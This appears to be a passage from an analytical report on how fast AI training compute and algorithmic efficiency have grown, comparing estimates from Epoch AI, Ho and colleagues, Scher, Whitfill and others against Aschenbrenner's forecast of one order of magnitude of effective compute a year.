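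### How to fit the trend

Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models with an estimate of each one's training compute. For the trend in language models, it selects those that were among the top five by training compute when they came out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses 42 such models from 2020 onwards. The researchers plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date. Growth by a constant factor each year is a straight line on this plot, and the slope of the best-fitting line is the growth in OOMs per year.

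Selecting the top models excludes the many small ones that developers release every year. The exact cut-off makes little difference. In an analysis of models released up to May 2024, Epoch AI tried cut-offs from the top one to the top 20 and got similar growth rates. Two other choices matter more.

The first choice in measuring growth is the starting date. Training compute for notable language models as a whole grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but the early models were small compared with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Language models caught up around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 appeared, and from then on training compute for the ten largest grew 5.0x a year (90% interval: 3.1x to 7.3x). A trend that starts in 2020 therefore leaves out most of the one-off catch-up between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

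The growth rate also depends on whether the analysis includes outliers. Training compute for the largest AI systems of every kind grew 4.2x a year after 2018 if the analysis excludes DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3x if it includes them, because those two programs used so much compute in 2017 that later growth looks slower. The lower rate is 0.52 OOM a year, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's figure. His rate is at the low end of reasonable estimates from the data at the time, but Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x.

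Epoch AI also tested its recommendation on models whose compute it had already estimated. It started from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in May 2020 and extended the line to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Growth of 4x a year gave 1e25 FLOP and growth of 5x gave 3e25, on either side of its estimate of 2e25 for GPT-4. For December 2023 the two rates gave 4e25 and 8e25, and its estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, was 5e25. (The test is not fully independent, since both models were in the data behind the trend.)

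### More chips, longer runs, better chips

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these for frontier models from 2018 on:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 0.23 | 41% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53x | 0.18 | 33% |
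| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 0.15 | 27% |

The product of the three growth rates is about 3.6x a year, while total compute for the same set of models grew by 4.2x a year. The two figures differ mainly because the database lacks the chip count or training time for some models. Utilization may also have risen by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had an estimate for it.

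Two of the three sources of growth raise costs proportionally, since doubling the number of chips or the number of days doubles the bill. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise by 3.5x a year, or 0.54 OOM. Compute grows by 5x a year, or 0.7 OOM, so higher spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth. The rest comes from cheaper computation, which contributes 5 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.4x a year. This is close to the 1.49x yearly improvement in AI chip performance per dollar since 2023. Longer training runs are the source most likely to run out first, because Epoch AI judges that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense.

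### The largest run and the best model

The trend since 2020 includes the quick growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on growth after GPT-4, and estimates of that growth vary with the choice of model.

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5e26 FLOP. That is 24 times GPT-4's 2.1e25, or 1.4 OOMs in 2.3 years, a rate of 0.6 OOM a year. The uncertainty about GPT-4's compute alone allows a rate anywhere from 0.45 to 0.77, so this comparison is too imprecise to distinguish Aschenbrenner's rate from Epoch AI's. Grok 4's compute is also disputed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions other estimates closer to 1e26, as well as a claim it describes as dubious that xAI had completed a run of 1e27 FLOP.

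OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, gives a slightly lower rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Each H100 can do about 9.9e14 FLOP a second. With 63,000 chips, 122 days (the middle of each range on a log scale) and a utilization of one third, the total is about 2.2e26 FLOP. At the same utilization, the low ends of both ranges give 1e26 FLOP and the high ends give 4.7e26. The middle estimate is roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute, or 1 OOM in a little under two years.

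Training compute grew much more slowly for the best models than for the largest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes in a footnote that most state-of-the-art models in the 2.5 years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used well over three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating their rivals.

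| Model counted | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Years after GPT-4 | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run with an estimate (Grok 4) | 24x | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's largest by early 2025 (GPT-4.5) | about 10x | 1.9 | about 0.5 |
| Most state-of-the-art models to September 2025 | under 3x | 2.5 | under 0.2 |

At Aschenbrenner's rate, training compute should have grown 18-fold in 2.5 years. The largest runs kept pace, while most of the best models fell short by a factor of at least six.

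The largest training run shows how much compute a developer is able and willing to put into one model, which is what a forecast of future runs needs. But Aschenbrenner wants to explain gains in capability, so he needs to count the compute used to train the models that achieved them. A forecaster who pairs Grok 4's compute with the capability of a rival that used a fifth as much credits the extra compute with progress that came from better methods. Selecting the top five models by compute has the same drawback, because it favours developers who use compute inefficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives Grok 3 and Grok 4 as examples of models that were probably inefficient for their size.

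### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. OpenAI has not published the figures, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Its explanation runs as follows:

1. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Tripling the post-training therefore added only about 2% to the total, while tripling the pre-training almost tripled it.
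2. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much larger amounts of post-training pay off, by training models to reason through a problem before answering. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.
3. With these techniques, a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. To illustrate, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now get by with $20 million and $2 million.
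4. OpenAI could not easily apply the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. They require many experiments, which take more time and compute on a larger model, and a great deal of specially prepared training material.
5. Competitors were pressing, especially Anthropic in programming, so OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

The tenfold saving in the third step is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. Epoch AI also considers whether OpenAI wanted a model that was cheaper to run. It doubts that this explains the choice, because OpenAI could have trained a large model first and then transferred its abilities to a smaller one.

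A shortage of chips also discouraged larger training runs. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP, about what the old pattern called for, would take at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments too, and Josh You called tying up so many for months "pretty irresponsible".

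If this account is right, GPT-5 marks a pause in the growth of training compute, because developers could not keep making such gains with so little added compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and each tripling after that would at least double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, though it said a lack of good training data might prevent this.

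### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company said the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they were Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). These chips are about two and a half times as fast as the H100s that Epoch AI assumes for GPT-4.5. Unless the run was unusually short, Astra used more compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's prediction was correct.

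How much more is unknown. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details. There seems to be no public estimate in FLOP of the training compute for Astra or other leading 2026 models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Google's Gemini 4.

Knowing the number of chips narrows the range only a little. If OpenAI used 100,000 Blackwell chips at a utilization of one third, a run as long as GPT-4.5's would use between 6e26 and 1.2e27 FLOP, and a nine-month run about 2e27. At lower precision, which these chips can run about twice as fast, the nine-month run would reach 4e27. Measured from GPT-4, these totals imply growth of 0.4 to 0.65 OOM a year. The essay's 0.5 is inside that range. Epoch AI's 0.7 is slightly above it, though more chips or a higher utilization could raise the top of the range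 to 0.7.

The fitted trend does not settle the matter either. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year, so the trend is probably based on few models from after 2025. Outsiders can no longer check how much physical compute the best current models used and have to rely on what developers choose to announce.

### What belongs in the count

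All these figures cover only the final training run. Before it, a developer runs experiments at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the total the final runs make up. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares. Denain and Wu converted the estimated FLOP of each company's released models into money:

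cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Dividing a run's total FLOP by the FLOP per second each chip achieves, then by 3,600, gives the number of chip-hours. Assuming chips with the H100's peak speed, 25% utilization, and a price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 1e25 FLOP costs about $22 million. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai, and 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. These estimates have wide error bars, and excluding one family of video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. The shares also measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual FLOP.

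The choice of boundary affects the growth rate only if that share changes, as it did with GPT-5. OpenAI's final run shrank, but its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Its total computing capacity, including the chips that serve customers, grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is 0.6 OOM a year, three times the upper limit for growth in the compute of most state-of-the-art models over a similar period.

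The compute of the final run is the better figure to use with a scaling law, since scaling laws leave out earlier experiments. Those experiments still add to effective compute, because researchers use them to find more efficient methods, which Aschenbrenner counts as algorithmic progress.

Compute is harder to count when a model's training data comes from another model. A developer can have a large model write text or worked solutions and then train a smaller model on them. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that this can reduce the compute a model needs for broadly similar abilities by a factor of several. Suppose that a model trained with 5e25 FLOP learned partly from the outputs of one trained with 2e26. The smaller model's own training compute is 0.4 OOM above GPT-4's, but including the larger model's brings the total to 2.5e26, or 1.1 OOMs above. The difference is a year of growth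 at Epoch AI's rate. Leaving out the larger model's compute makes the smaller one look more efficient than it was, but if the larger model supplies data for ten others, adding all of its compute to each of them counts the same compute ten times.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, since much of its compute goes to having the model attempt problems and so generate the material it learns from. Epoch AI excluded the AlphaGo programs from its preferred trend partly because most of their compute went to generating games in this way. Leading language models are becoming more like those programs as post-training grows. According to Axios, OpenAI also told reporters that other models had, for the first time, played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, but did not indicate whether "largest-ever" included the compute those models used.

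## How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

Aschenbrenner assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves by 0.5 OOM a year. The main study of language models published before his essay estimated 0.43 OOM a year. Later central estimates range from 0.2 to 1.8 OOMs a year, a much wider spread than for physical compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines whether AI progress could accelerate by itself without more chips, and finds that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency improvement accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer.

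Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than compute because researchers can't count it directly. They infer it from how much compute models used and how well those models perform, and they have two main ways to do this.

### Fixing a performance level

The simpler way is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute that anyone has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition, using AlexNet's accuracy as the level, and found that the compute needed to match it halved every 16 months, a fall of 0.23 OOM a year.

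The estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency depends heavily on the performance level that models must reach. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that Hernandez and Brown's estimate could vary by about a factor of ten between an easy level and a hard one. Old designs can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so better methods seem to have saved little, but they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard level, which makes the saving look enormous.

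Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score threshold (5, 10, 15 and so on), he picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. He then fitted a line through the logarithm of their compute against release date, and the slope of that line is the yearly gain in OOMs.

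The median slope was 1.21 OOMs a year, or 16x. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was 1.76 OOMs a year, or 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

### Fitting a scaling law

The second way uses all the models at once, whatever their performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a standard scaling law and let the effective amounts of parameters and data grow with time:

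L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. A and B set how much loss comes from having too few parameters and too little data, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow.

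The other two lines account for algorithmic progress. Y is the year a model came out, and Y₀ is a reference year. α′ and β′ are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. For example, if β′ is 0.5, a token used one year after the reference year is equivalent to e^0.5, or about 1.6, tokens from the reference year.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute from better methods grows at the rate α′ + β′. Its doubling time in years is ln 2 (0.693) divided by that sum.

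Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted the formula to the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They tried about 90 variants and chose one that predicted the losses of held-out models well. This variant sets E to zero, because the data were not enough to estimate E precisely and including it hardly changed the result. They estimated that effective compute from better methods doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

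A doubling time of 8.4 months gives 12 / 8.4 = 1.43 doublings a year. Each doubling is log₁₀ 2 = 0.301 OOM, so the rate is 1.43 × 0.301 = 0.43 OOM a year, or 2.7x. People usually round this to 3x. The interval converts to 0.25 to 0.80 OOM a year, or 1.8x to 6.3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 study for a range of roughly 2x to 6x.

Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier used a similar formula for image recognition and found a doubling time of nine months. That is 0.40 OOM a year, the figure Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses for their result.

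The 2024 trend implies very large gains over several years. Ho and colleagues calculate that improvements in pre-training methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using 22,000 times more compute. But they found no gain as large as 10,000x in their data, and they warn against assuming that a tiny new model could now match a large old one.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with capability, the score its authors worked out from many benchmarks. The formula is simpler:

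C = k × ln F + b

C is capability and F is training compute in FLOP. The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute with the same method, and b is the quality of the method. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family were trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so algorithmic efficiency grew about 6x a year, or 0.77 OOM.

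At that rate, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with no increase in compute. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so methods would account for a little over half of the gain. This is close to Aschenbrenner's assumption that compute and algorithms contribute equally.

### The estimates

Prices offer a third, less direct measure. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), as quoted by Scher, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5x to 10x a year for frontier models. They then looked only at open models, which anyone can download and run, to remove the effects of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year. But this measures the cost of running models, and a developer can lower that cost by training a smaller model for longer, which doesn't necessarily reduce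 training compute.

Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He guessed that algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year, counting all training compute, and put 80% probability on a rate between 2x and 50x. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

The first three rows of the table describe past progress. Two concern image recognition, and the third covers only pre-training up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

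| Estimate | Data and period | Method | Gain per year (interval) | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (history) | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Fixed level | 1.7x | 0.23 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (history) | Image recognition, from 2012 | Fitted formula | 2.5x (95%: 1.4x to 8x) | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.90) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) (history) | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Fitted formula | 2.7x (95%: 1.8x to 6.3x) | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.80) |
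| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Prices of open models | Prices, less hardware savings | about 3x | about 0.5 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores of models to 2025 | Fitted formula | 6x (1x to 50x across Llama families) | 0.8 (0 to 1.7) |
| MIRI (2025) | Language models, 2023–2025 | Fixed levels | 16x to 60x | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Anson Ho's guess (2026) | All of the evidence | Judgement | 10x (80%: 2x to 50x) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |

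The 2024 study's interval is now too narrow. Updated data widen it to between 1.5x and 64x a year, or 0.2 to 1.8 OOMs, which includes nearly every central estimate in the table.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that the 2024 study agrees closely with two other figures, the 3x from prices and a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement with the price figure is less impressive than it looks, because the 2024 study is about the compute needed to reach a given loss and the price figure is about the cost of running a finished model, and the two could easily have improved at different rates.

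### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's figures are much higher than the others partly because he measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Aschenbrenner's projection depends on progress at the frontier, which is how much the highest capability developers can reach with a given amount of compute rises as methods improve.

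Catch-up progress is easier to observe than frontier progress, because the old model and the newer model that matches it with less compute both exist. Measuring frontier progress requires a comparison with a model that nobody has built. To measure how much effective compute OpenAI has gained from better methods since GPT-4, for example, someone would have to scale up GPT-4's recipe until it matched a current model. Researchers instead train small models with the old recipe and extrapolate, or use model families such as Llama as a substitute.

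There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster. The first developer to reach a capability shows everyone else that it is possible, and often how. Later developers can also train on text from the first model. But if returns to compute fall sharply at the frontier, a better method could be worth a great deal of compute there. Scher does not claim to know how sharply they fall.

The results also depend on the starting model. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that Scher's results relied on two inefficient models, xAI's Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. A developer that matches an inefficient model with much less compute may only have avoided its waste. When Scher excluded those two models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong but still considered the method unreliable.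 He also thought newer models scored well partly because developers had trained them with the benchmarks in mind. He agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up.

The two made similar forecasts for the following year. Scher expected a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match one of the most efficient models of September 2025, and Shah expected about 13-fold. Scher's 80% interval for catch-up in general was 2-fold to 200-fold.

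Comparing two of Alibaba's Qwen models shows how such rapid gains arise. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, a reduction equivalent to about 40x a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it cost more to run on the index because it produced so many more tokens. Before the later training that taught them to answer and reason, the two models were very close in ability. Training compute still fell tenfold, but some of the improvement in scores came from using more compute to run the model.

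### How few models there are

Scher fitted each line to two to eight record-setting models. At a score of 45, the fitted rate was 30,000x a year, based on six models released within seven months. At 50, it was 2.1x a year, based on two models released five weeks apart. He gave the rate at 50 no weight, but the rate at 45 raised his weighted average from about 25x a year to 57x. The median is therefore a better summary.

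Comparing models released close together can give absurdly high estimates of annual efficiency growth. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Most of the fivefold gap must have existed before either model came out, because OpenAI and xAI were using different methods at the same time.

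The *Rosetta Stone* estimate has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Its value of k depends on 12 models, four from each Llama family. With a lower k, extra compute seems to help less, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to methods. Using Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4x a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried the fixed-level method and got rates from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x.

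The 2024 study covered many more models, but compute grew and methods improved over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. It also leaves out everything after pre-training. Newer estimates capture some gains from post-training because they use the scores of finished models, but hardly any developers publish how much compute post-training took. If the estimate of a model's compute omits a large reinforcement-learning run, the model looks more efficient than it is.

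The first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold saving, so we know post-training can produce large gains, but we can't infer from this how often such gains will occur. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3x a year for post-training but hasn't explained how it was derived.

### Whitfill's objection

Under the formula in the 2024 study, all models from the same date have the same algorithmic efficiency, so Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory would all have been equally efficient in 2025. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption is false and can distort the estimated rate of progress in either direction.

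Laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after they know how good their methods are. Suppose the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data. Both the methods and the data lower their models' loss, but the formula attributes the whole reduction in loss to the data. This overstates the effect of extra data and makes the estimate of algorithmic progress too low.

The formula can instead attribute too much of the improvement over the years to better methods. A laboratory with better methods may not collect a huge dataset because it can beat its rivals without one. Weaker laboratories then use more data and still do no better, which makes data look less useful than it is.

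Whitfill has some evidence for the second case. Researchers who varied the amount of data while keeping the method fixed found that β, the exponent for data, was about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress in using data is the yearly fall in the data term divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high.

The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not the yearly multiple. If it held for the whole estimate, algorithmic efficiency would double every 76 months instead of every 8.4. It would grow about 1.12x a year instead of 2.7x, or 0.05 OOM instead of 0.43. This would remove almost all of the algorithmic half of Aschenbrenner's projection.

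Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument. He derived it only for data, not parameters, and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their dataset. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, Whitfill found that a moderate correlation between methods and data could make the estimate as low as 16.5% or as high as 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation. He warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

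His remedy is to run experiments in which the researcher chooses both the compute and the method. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports one such experiment. Switching from the methods and data of 2019 to those of 2025 reduced the compute needed for a given score about 15-fold, or 1.57x a year. At 12% a year, the saving over those six years would have been only about twofold. The full ninefold correction therefore looks too large, at least if better data counts as efficiency, though a smaller correction is quite possible. The experimental rate of 0.2 OOM a year is less than half the rate Aschenbrenner assumes.

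### Better data and distillation

The same experiment tried to separate better data from better algorithms. The researchers took seven public model recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to that of OLMo-2, an open model whose recipe stands for 2025, and seven public collections of training text from the same years. They trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 1e19 FLOP, the data improvements alone saved 12x and the model improvements alone saved 3.7x. In OOMs, about two thirds of the gain came from data. (Multiplied together, the two savings would be 44x, well above the 15x that the researchers measured when they changed both.)

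Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had proposed this kind of test and predicted that data would matter more. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits this to larger datasets that match the tested tasks much more closely. Early models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Newer ones also learn from synthetic mathematics and programming problems, and from answers that developers pay doctors and other experts to write. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of about $1 billion.

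Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence, and the experiment also has serious limits. Its largest runs used about half a millionth of GPT-4's compute. Small models have little capacity and benefit more from carefully selected text, whereas large models can learn from a huge, messy collection. Many design improvements also exist to keep very large training runs stable, so they don't help small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measured a total gain of only about 8x at a very small scale, so gains that grow with scale could explain part of the gap between this experiment and the faster estimates.

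Measured progress in data also depends on the choice of test. One collection in the experiment, the Pile, includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, and models trained on it did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The researchers suggest that such material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A different set of benchmarks could have reversed the order. The 2024 study may have found a lower rate than the newer ones partly because it measured loss on fixed collections of general text, where practice on exam-style questions should help much less than it does on benchmarks.

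Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can also greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, a reduction of about 33x. This only works if the larger model already exists. If the largest model so far took 1e25 FLOP to train, distillation can produce a similar model with less compute, but it does not let the developer train a more capable one with the same 1e25 FLOP. It therefore helps developers catch up faster but does not add to effective compute at the frontier.

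It is unclear how much distillation contributes to the estimates. The *Rosetta Stone* paper estimates 6x a year without distilled models and gets similar results with them. But developers often do not disclose distillation, so the paper cannot have excluded every distilled model. Scher sees no reason to exclude such models from a measure of catch-up, because later developers will normally have earlier models to learn from. That is right for his question, but it makes his 16x to 60x a poor figure to add to Aschenbrenner's count.

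### What this means for continuing the trend

If better data supplied most of the gain, the trend depends on finding more of it. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and selecting more carefully from a fixed stock must eventually stop helping. Developers can add synthetic data, whose value at scale the experiment did not test, or pay people to produce new material. Millidge guesses that spending on data grows about as fast as spending on compute, 3x to 4x a year, from a much lower base. If he is right, the algorithmic half of the projection also depends on rising budgets. The gains may also be less general than the word "efficiency" implies, because data made for particular tasks improves those tasks most.

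Millidge sees signs that new designs and training methods are starting to contribute more. Such progress can be uneven. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer, the design language models have used since 2017, was worth a 7.2x increase in compute, or nearly two years of average progress. A trend that includes a few inventions of this size may not continue smoothly over as few as four years.

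A faster rate also helps Aschenbrenner's forecast less than it first appears to, because it applies to the past as well. If algorithms improved by 1 OOM a year instead of 0.5, they contributed about 4 OOMs over the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 instead of 2. That makes the first jump larger, so the second would have to be larger to match it. The table assumes that physical compute grew by 3.7 OOMs during the first jump and grows by 0.5 OOM a year afterward.

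| Algorithmic OOMs per year, before and after GPT-4 | Size of the first jump | Years to an equal second jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (Whitfill's full correction) | 3.9 OOMs | 7.1 |
| 0.5 (Aschenbrenner) | 5.7 OOMs | 5.7 |
| 1.0 (Ho's guess) | 7.7 OOMs | 5.1 |
| 1.7 (top of Ho's interval) | 10.5 OOMs | 4.8 |

The highest rate is 34 times the lowest, but the waiting time for an equal jump differs by only about half. A change in the rate after GPT-4 would affect the wait more. If algorithms improved by 0.5 OOM a year up to GPT-4 and by 1 OOM a year afterwards, the jump would take 3.8 years. If they slowed from 1 OOM a year to 0.5, it would take 7.7 years.

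Evidence that algorithmic progress has accelerated is weak. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared progress before and after several dates between 2016 and 2020 and found no clear sign of a drastic acceleration, though their method could have missed a smaller one. Their data also end before reasoning models appeared. Ho thinks progress may have sped up since then, but this is hard to check without public figures on post-training compute.

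## Whether compute, algorithms and post-training add up to one number

Half of Aschenbrenner's 1 OOM a year comes from physical compute and half from algorithmic efficiency. This sum works as a forecast only if a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. If the saving grows with scale, part of the efficiency trend results from compute growth, and slower compute growth would also slow efficiency gains. His sum leaves out post-training and tools. Researchers who have tried to convert these into OOMs have found gains from zero to more than three and a half, depending on the task.

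### Parallel lines and steeper lines

Let c be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that an increase of 1 in c is one OOM. Suppose that capability rises along a straight line for an old method, P = a + kc, and along another for a new method, P = a′ + k′c. The slopes k and k′ are the capability gained per OOM. If the old method needs g more OOMs than the new one to reach the same capability, then

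a + k(c + g) = a′ + k′c

g = (a′ − a)/k + (k′/k − 1)c

Here g is the compute-equivalent gain in orders of magnitude. If the lines are parallel, k′ equals k, so the second term is zero and g is the same at every scale. If the new line is steeper, g grows with compute.

For example, suppose the old method gains 10 points per OOM, the new one gains 12, and both score the same at 1e20 FLOP. To match the new method, the old one needs 0.6 OOM (4x) more compute at 1e23 and 1 OOM (10x) more at 1e25. A developer who already uses the new method and goes from 1e23 to 1e25 adds 2 OOMs of physical compute, and the measured efficiency gain rises by 0.4 OOM without any new algorithm. The total of 2.4 OOMs is correct relative to the old method, but the extra 0.4 depends entirely on the increase in physical compute.

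The same algebra works for loss. In the scaling law L − E = A/C^α, the base-10 logarithm of L − E falls by α for each OOM of compute. If a new algorithm changes the exponent from α to α′, each further OOM of compute adds α′/α − 1 OOMs to the algorithm's gain in effective compute.

### Rebuilding the past gain from its parts

Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain up to 2023 using a statistical fit that does not identify most of the improvements behind the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the gain piece by piece. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

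Most single changes reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. The largest of these, a change in where the model rescales its internal values, gave a 1.87x saving. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave 1.67x, and a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44x. Changing the schedule for the size of the adjustments made almost no difference.

The combined saving was also smaller than the separate gains predicted. The modern design needed 7.9x less compute than an LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer, but multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x. Adding their OOMs would therefore overstate the total by 0.4 OOMs. One possible reason is that the components of each design suit one another, so an old component may perform worse inside a modern model than it did in its original setting. This would exaggerate the measured gain from replacing it.

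The size of this shortfall is unclear. For four changes made since 2017, the separate gains multiply to 3.55x, while the combined gain is 1.33x when estimated from fitted lines and 2.7x when estimated from individual training curves. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found almost no shortfall in a similar experiment. In a model of about 50 million parameters, three improvements had a combined gain of 3.5x, and their separate gains multiply to 3.65x.

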